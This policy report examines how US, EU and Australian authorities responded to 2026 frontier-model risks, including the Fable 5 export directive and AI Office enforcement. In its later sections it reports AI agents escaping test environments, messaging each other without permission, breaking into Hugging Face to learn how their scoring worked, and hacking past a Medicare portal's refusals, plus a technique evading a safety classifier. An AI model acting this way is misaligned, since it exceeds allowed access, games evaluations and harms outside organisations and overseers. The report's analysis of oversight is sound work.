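Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published no technical evidence against it.

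Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said the assessment was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reported. His testimony doesn't establish that CAISI had recommended a restriction, and Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

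CAISI's clearest role came afterwards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the restriction. Outsiders could not check this against a CAISI report, because days before the letter, officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reviews.

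On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, perhaps because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which other partners could get access to Mythos 5.

### An export control as an emergency brake

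Export law lets the Commerce Department send a company a private "is-informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

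The letter takes effect immediately, and the company must stop until it receives a licence. Kessler said the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, do not have to approve the letter. The letter is particularly effective against a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch the model off within hours.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support for the concern about military intelligence, but it knew of no precedent for using these provisions to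 require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The department also had to treat remote use of a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that letting a customer use software over the internet, without handing over the underlying technology, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's drafters thought the department lacked it.

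Even if the legal theory is sound, an export control is poorly suited to AI safety because it depends on who receives the technology. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while the company's foreign researchers would have been barred from helping to fix it. An export control also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own tests and did not involve a customer. A letter to Anthropic also does not restrict other developers' models, such as Kimi K2.7.

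Export law also has no standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks, so Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but that is too vague for another developer to follow. The negotiations were still useful because Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

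### A limited release for GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5. About 20 companies got access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and planned to make the model generally available "in the coming weeks". It described the first customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios wrote that the government had approved them, while Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote that the government had to clear them first. Both accounts make the arrangement sound much more like licensing than OpenAI's does.

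The request came after the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office raised concerns, according to a report in The Information cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted American intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models. It did not publicly cite a specific test result, and TechSpot found the criteria for choosing customers unclear.

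No law required OpenAI to agree, but the company had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening. In July, Kessler made the threat fairly explicit when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

GPT-5.6 was in effect a trial of that route. OpenAI showed the model to the government for about a month, including in meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House, and then released it to a vetted group. The limited release was less disruptive than the letter to Anthropic because nobody had built a business on GPT-5.6 yet. It also gave officials influence over which companies got a powerful new tool first. Mondaq noted that the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company left out would struggle to show that the choice was unfair.

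### Gold Eagle

The executive order also gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration unveiled the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

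Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws from companies and agencies, checks them, ranks them by urgency and coordinates the fixes. It is also meant to stop organisations from duplicating each other's software scans. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun taking reports. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* said the announcement gave few details of how Gold Eagle would work in practice.

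Fixing a flaw protects people from any model that could find it, including an open-weight one that no government can recall, whereas restricting a model protects them only from that model. But Gold Eagle relies on "existing authorities and resources" and voluntary cooperation, and the order does not give it the power to make a hospital or a bank install a fix.

Of the four steps, only the export directive legally bound an AI company:

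| Step | Legal power | Public technical evidence | CAISI's part | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | President's authority over federal agencies | None cited | Not named; parent agency consulted | 8 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview |
| Export directive, 12 June | Export law | None from the government | Tested the safeguards, with little apparent influence on the decision | 3 days after launch; lifted 18 days later |
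| GPT-5.6 limited release, 26 June | None; a request | None cited | Not mentioned in reports of the request | About a month of previews before launch |
| Gold Eagle, 14 July | Executive order and existing agency powers | None cited | Not among the agencies named | 42 days after the order, which allowed 30 |

### Whether speed justified the method

Congress had given no agency the power to stop an unsafe model, and passing a law would have taken months, but export law was already in force. A mistaken pause is also easier to undo than a wave of cyberattacks, so an official with alarming but uncertain evidence could reasonably stop a release and then test the model.

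That argument is weaker here because a basic check would have been quick. On the evening of the directive, Anthropic was already saying GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had demonstrated. CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and could probably have tried Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 before Lutnick signed. If GPT-5.5 had matched Fable 5, restricting Fable 5 alone would have protected very little.

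The pause also disrupted security work, because the partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks or more. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls and commit to a new way of assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

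For developers, the main problem was unpredictability. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A company that has cooperated this much with government testers cannot easily tell what more it should do.

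Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evaluations the decision was based on, whether other public models had the same capability and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the export law it was relying on.

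Affected customers also had little chance to contest the decision. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but 18 days is very little time for a court to rule on a new legal theory.

The episode could also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon's cloud service offered Fable 5, so Amazon also lost a product after its researchers' findings reached the government. The next company in that position may tell only the developer, in which case the government would learn of the flaw later or not at all.

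Some of these faults could be fixed without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds as a formal export category, so that all developers would know what concerned it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies involved, have asked for more. Anthropic wants a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases, somewhat like the EU AI Act's. On 2 June, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI, though *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (The Decoder) pointed out that such a rule would favour large, well-funded developers.

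### The framework nobody outside has seen

The 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework fell on 1 August. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they would really be voluntary.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and there has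 been no sign of publication since.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the benchmark's exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. But the order doesn't require the framework to be classified, only the benchmarking, and publishing a start date or a description of the review process wouldn't help an attacker. Without the framework's text, outsiders also can't tell whether the administration's reported September request to keep new models from UK AISI was part of the framework or a separate decision.

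On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary accord under which the companies are to hire outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described the accord as an apparent move away from government scrutiny of models before release and towards what Trump called "self-policing".

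## The European AI Office: strong legal powers and a small staff

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to take a dangerous model off the European market, so the Commission doesn't have to rely on a broad reading of export law to stop one. The Commission holds the Act's enforcement powers, and the AI Office does the daily work. In the first four months after enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the only power the office is publicly known to have used is the mildest, the request for information.

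### The powers, article by article

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, so the office can find out about a powerful model before its release. But the threshold does not measure what a model can do.

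Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

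The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that discovers an alarming new ability in a model before any harm occurs may therefore have no incident to report.

Article 90 partly fills this gap by letting a scientific panel send the office a "qualified alert" when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The risk doesn't have to match any existing test, so the article is well suited to novel risks. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June. Several work for organisations that test frontier models, but confidentiality agreements with developers may limit what they can tell the panel.

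Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes other ways for outsiders to reach the office. Employees and contractors of AI companies can report problems anonymously, and businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. But the general complaints tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties. A company hacked by an AI agent would therefore have no formal complaint channel unless it also builds on the agent's underlying model.

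Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the office, after consulting a board of member states' representatives, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can demand access to the model through an API, the interface other software uses to run it, or through other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't mention versions of a model with reduced safeguards, but this wording seems broad enough to cover them.

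Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider for breaking its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring an order. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Article | Power or duty | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
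|---|---|---|
| 55 | Providers report serious incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic reported theirs |
| 90 | Scientific panel alerts the office | None |
| 91 | Requests for information | August and November |
| 92 | Evaluation with access to the model | None |
| 93 | Orders to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fines | None |

### How an unexpected capability would move through the steps

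Suppose agents built on a model on sale in the EU begin renting servers for themselves. No one has been harmed, so the developer files no incident report. A member of the scientific panel notices the behaviour on 1 March. The times below are guesses, except for the 18 days for a reply, which is how long OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly took to answer the office's November questions.

| Step | Days | What takes the time |
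|---|---|---|
| Alert | 14 | The panel agrees on its reasons and writes them down |
| Request for information | 25 | A week to inform the board and draft questions, then 18 days for the reply |
| Analysis of the reply | 21 | Technical and legal staff check the documents |
| Evaluation | 28 | Two weeks to consult the board and arrange access, then two weeks of testing |
| Order | 21 | The provider responds and the Commission decides |

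The order would arrive after 109 days, on 18 June. Testing takes only 14 of those days, and correspondence, consultation and analysis take most of the rest.

Under the Act, the office can evaluate a model if a provider's answers were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. In the second case, it does not have to request information first. Skipping the request and the analysis would save 46 days, reducing the total to 63.

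The Commission might be able to act even sooner. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article sets no such condition for ordering a model restricted or withdrawn. EU law still requires any measure to be proportionate, and a court could annul an order based on suspicion alone, so officials would probably want test results first.

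An order would also apply only in the EU, so it would have little effect on a model sold only in the United States.

### Staff, leadership and pay

Published staff counts for A3, the unit that supervises frontier models, range from 36 to more than 40. Stan gave 36, and tportal, a Croatian news site relaying a Politico report, gave 37. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38. Before enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The sources may have counted at different times or defined staff differently.

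The European AI Office has 145 employees in six teams. About 70 of them work in the two teams closest to enforcement, including 34 in the team that handles regulation and compliance. Not everyone in these two teams works on frontier models.

In July AP reported that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people". These posts would add to the existing 145, but Soares found that the Commission had only proposed them and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The office therefore could not count on them when enforcement began. The AI safety team also numbers 38, but this is a coincidence.

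The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, managed it during that time, while the unit was overseeing work on the code of practice. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. He had seven months to prepare for enforcement. The unit's AI safety lead, Simon Möller, came from Google.

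Recruitment has been slow, partly because of the EU's rigid pay levels, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The Commission pays staff on fixed scales based on grade and seniority, so a manager can't simply offer a sought-after researcher more money. UK AISI, by contrast, can add a technical allowance to civil service pay.

Hiring procedures add to the delay. Permanent EU officials normally have to pass a competition that can take a year or more. The office can hire specialists faster on temporary contracts, though many of these are capped at six years. Candidates usually also need to be EU citizens, which rules out many researchers in London and San Francisco.

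The office also has to keep the specialists it hires. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by the time enforcement began, tportal reported. Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needed to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication.

Outside experts can make up for some of this. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became the office's lead scientific adviser. He also sits on the scientific panel, which has more members than A3 has staff. But most panel members have academic jobs, so the office can't assume they will be free for two weeks of testing at short notice.

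### The first requests

The office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

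The documents were titled "Simple request for information", so they were not binding decisions. Under EU competition law, companies can decline to answer a simple request but risk a fine if they answer misleadingly. Accounts differ on how far this applies to AI models. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding. Euractiv also says that companies must answer, but adds that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine them for not answering. A provider could therefore gain some time by ignoring the first request.

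The safety questions went only to certain developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside testers had, what developers did with the testers' recommendations, and how companies monitored models after release. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

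In October Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). Both American companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

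The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, according to the European Commission. It also discussed how well people can monitor new models and whether AI could improve itself. The office already knew about the summer's intrusions before the meeting, and there is no public sign that the panel has sent a formal alert.

The office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

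In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that developers did not always know what their agents were doing. A duty to report is of little use for incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

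The companies answered on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* by KultureGeek, a small technology site that appears to be the only public source for the date. In December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The office has not announced an evaluation of any model.

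That is slow for a safety response, since OpenAI disclosed its break-in in July. But the intrusions were over before the office had any powers, and investigating a past failure is less urgent than responding to an ongoing danger. The office might therefore act faster in an emergency than it did in the autumn, but it hasn't yet shown publicly that it can.

The AI Office's draft procedural rules suggest that officials expect some cases to last for years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. These limits apply to fines, so they would not prevent a quick order to restrict a model.

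### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the summer's intrusions began in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers therefore think the office has no authority over the incidents, which would prevent it from bringing a case against the companies.

The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger if the model was already on sale in the EU when its developer tested it, because the provider's duties for it had clearly begun.

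The Act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from its research exception. This is of limited help to the Commission because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and the companies had not meant their agents to attack anyone.

The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The intrusions that came to light in July 2026 happened between those dates, so the companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that predates its powers.

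For novel risks, whether the Act covers developers' own tests matters more than any fine, because developers often see a dangerous behaviour first in those tests, as OpenAI's engineers did. If the Act did not cover them, the office might have to wait until a model was on the market before it could demand access. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. That power would be doubtful if the companies' reading of the Act prevailed.

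### Washington and simplification at home

The office's powers are more secure than those of UK AISI or CAISI. Only the Commission can propose repealing the AI Act, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree. A British minister removed a subject from UK AISI's remit in a speech, but a new commissioner could not change the Act that way.

Changing the Act is easier than repealing it. In 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, that postponed most rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The package kept the August start date for enforcement against model providers and added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*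 (2026). The amendments therefore strengthened the Act in one respect, but they also showed businesses that the EU will move a deadline shortly before it arrives.

The Commission could also leave the law unchanged but enforce it leniently. It negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU, and the commissioners who oversee those talks would also decide whether to fine an American AI company. The AI Office is not an independent agency and could not impose the fine itself.

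The US government has already objected to European enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price", Soares reports. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration could treat AI Act enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

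The Google fine also shows that the Commission will sometimes act against an American company despite the political consequences. If it opened proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, or delayed for a long time, that would be better evidence of how it treats AI. A delay into January would not mean much by itself, since officials had the companies' answers for only a few weeks.

Political pressure may have eased since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that European leaders hoped the result would improve the chances of a global agreement on AI. The change could make enforcement politically easier, but it could also tempt the Commission to be lenient with American companies while it seeks Washington's support.

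### Disagreement over priorities

Campaigners began pressing for faster enforcement before the powers took effect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the office to concentrate its few staff on the developers of the most capable models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with "silence".

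That complaint was a little unfair. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, and that the Commission was already in talks with both companies (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But businesses that wanted to know whether they were at risk had no access to those talks.

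By November the demands were more specific. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, wrote an open letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary, and to check companies' claims about test results and computing power. These checks matter because the strictest duties depend on what companies say about themselves. This would require more technical staff, and Dagens PS puts the number needed for enforcement at over 150.

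Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, fears that the office will devote all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control. She told the same outlet that the office should not choose what to enforce based on headlines. In November she became co-chair of the forum through which companies and civil society advise the Commission on the Act.

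The office has so far also worked on subjects other than cybersecurity, sending copyright questions to more than 30 companies. But its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic have closely followed the summer's news, and Virkkunen said in October that the risks were currently mostly in cybersecurity. Putting cybersecurity first is sensible when agents have just broken into real companies, but it would be a poor long-term plan for novel risks because the next one may not involve hacking. Touzet, who wants the office to move faster, similarly warned against neglecting biological risks just because no incident had yet drawn attention to them.

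The office's workload is also growing. Since 2 December it has shared responsibility with national authorities for enforcing the new ban on non-consensual AI-generated sexual images, which carries fines of up to 7% of a company's turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

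## How governments learned that AI agents had broken into real systems

Other authorities besides the European Commission also heard about AI incidents late. During 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' systems, mostly during tests of the agents. UK AISI noticed what had happened in its own July tests. Companies discovered the other cases, so governments depended on the companies to tell them.

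### When each party found out

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government knew | When the public knew | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | From April | Unknown | Before the public did (European Commission); exact date unknown | 30 July | Anthropic; any others unknown |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | Late July | Unknown | 18 September | Google and its testing contractor |
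| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI and several Australian agencies |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July (law enforcement) | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
| OpenAI agent hacks a New South Wales government system | Around the start of October | Unknown | Within 48 hours, according to OpenAI | By 6 October | Unknown |

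Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* traces the Gemini cases to mistakes by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking ability. Irregular invented a company for Gemini to attack, but a real company had the same name, and Irregular had accidentally left the test connected to the internet. Irregular told Google in late July. Google says it informed the three companies and US federal authorities, but the date it did so is not public.

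Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Even if the breaches happened on the last day of May, 110 days passed before Google confirmed them. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had thought public disclosure unwarranted because the hacks caused no harm and the model stopped after identifying the companies as real.

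Anthropic went public sooner. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* says Anthropic reported its three cases in July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the date as 30 July and says the faulty tests went back to April.

### The signs OpenAI missed

AI agents at OpenAI first reached the internet on 26 May, 46 days before the main attack on Hugging Face. In late May, a team at the company saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident, repaired the service and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

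Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. By 16 July it had reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it publicly, but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and a day later it found that they had carried out the attack.

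Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) questioned whether companies' internal safeguards could keep pace with such models. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident, so this breach would be easier for them to catch than a novel risk.

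### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face case

Hugging Face published its technical account on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, released a 91-page outside review that OpenAI had requested.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their terms:

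- They read, or had AI agents read, about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning.
- They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.
- They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.
- They could not question the unreleased research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.
- They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
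- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they noted.

The visit was supposed to last two days. After the team raised questions about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. A two-day review would have been much weaker, and the longer one was possible only because of OpenAI's goodwill.

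The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected the scoring to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not built that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

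OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the signs from May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's response and planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR's report describes those instructions, which told agents to use only one specified flaw to attack each target.

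The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze them. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the team could not rule out that the agents had lied. METR disclosed these problems and acknowledged that it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

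METR wants future investigations to cover causes as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these investigations would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower investigations to establish the basic facts.

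No government body led a public inquiry into how the intrusion happened. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, for a Senate subcommittee, sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded records by 1 October. He complained that the company had redacted important details (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Both could produce useful documents, but neither is the kind of technical investigation METR proposed.

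### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and found an intrusion in Australia. In June, in an internal test, it had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, refused some of the agent's requests, the agent broke in and viewed files that were not public. The portal held no patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The break-in happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, although KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July.

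Nearly 100 pages of official messages, which the government released on 23 November, show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence:

| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
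| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and close the portal | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts". Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person on 1 September and that the breach did not come up. OpenAI's security team then treated the breach as an ordinary software flaw and wrote to an address meant for tips from the public.

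Services Australia made a similar mistake when it rated the incident "low" in impact. The rating was reasonable for the data involved, but the amount of data taken was a poor measure of the main concern, which was that an agent had hacked its way past a refusal. An AI specialist might have asked at once whether the agent had done the same elsewhere.

Services Australia did not tell the AI Safety Institute until an adviser to the responsible minister suggested it on 19 September, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief replied that his team had focused on verifying and fixing the flaw. Staff took the portal offline 34 minutes after they had confirmed the flaw and told the signals agency.

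### What Australia could do

The institute would have had little power even if it had heard on the first day. Australia set it up in early 2026 with A$30 million to monitor harms from AI and advise the government. It had no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, so it could ask OpenAI for transcripts but not demand them.

The wider government had more options, since it could close its own portal and search its own logs, and the signals agency helped with a forensic investigation. Yet officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion.

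A taskforce considered whether anyone had committed a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but nobody had told the agent to break in, so it would be hard to prove that a person intended the offence. The taskforce was also asked to assess whether the law suited AI agents.

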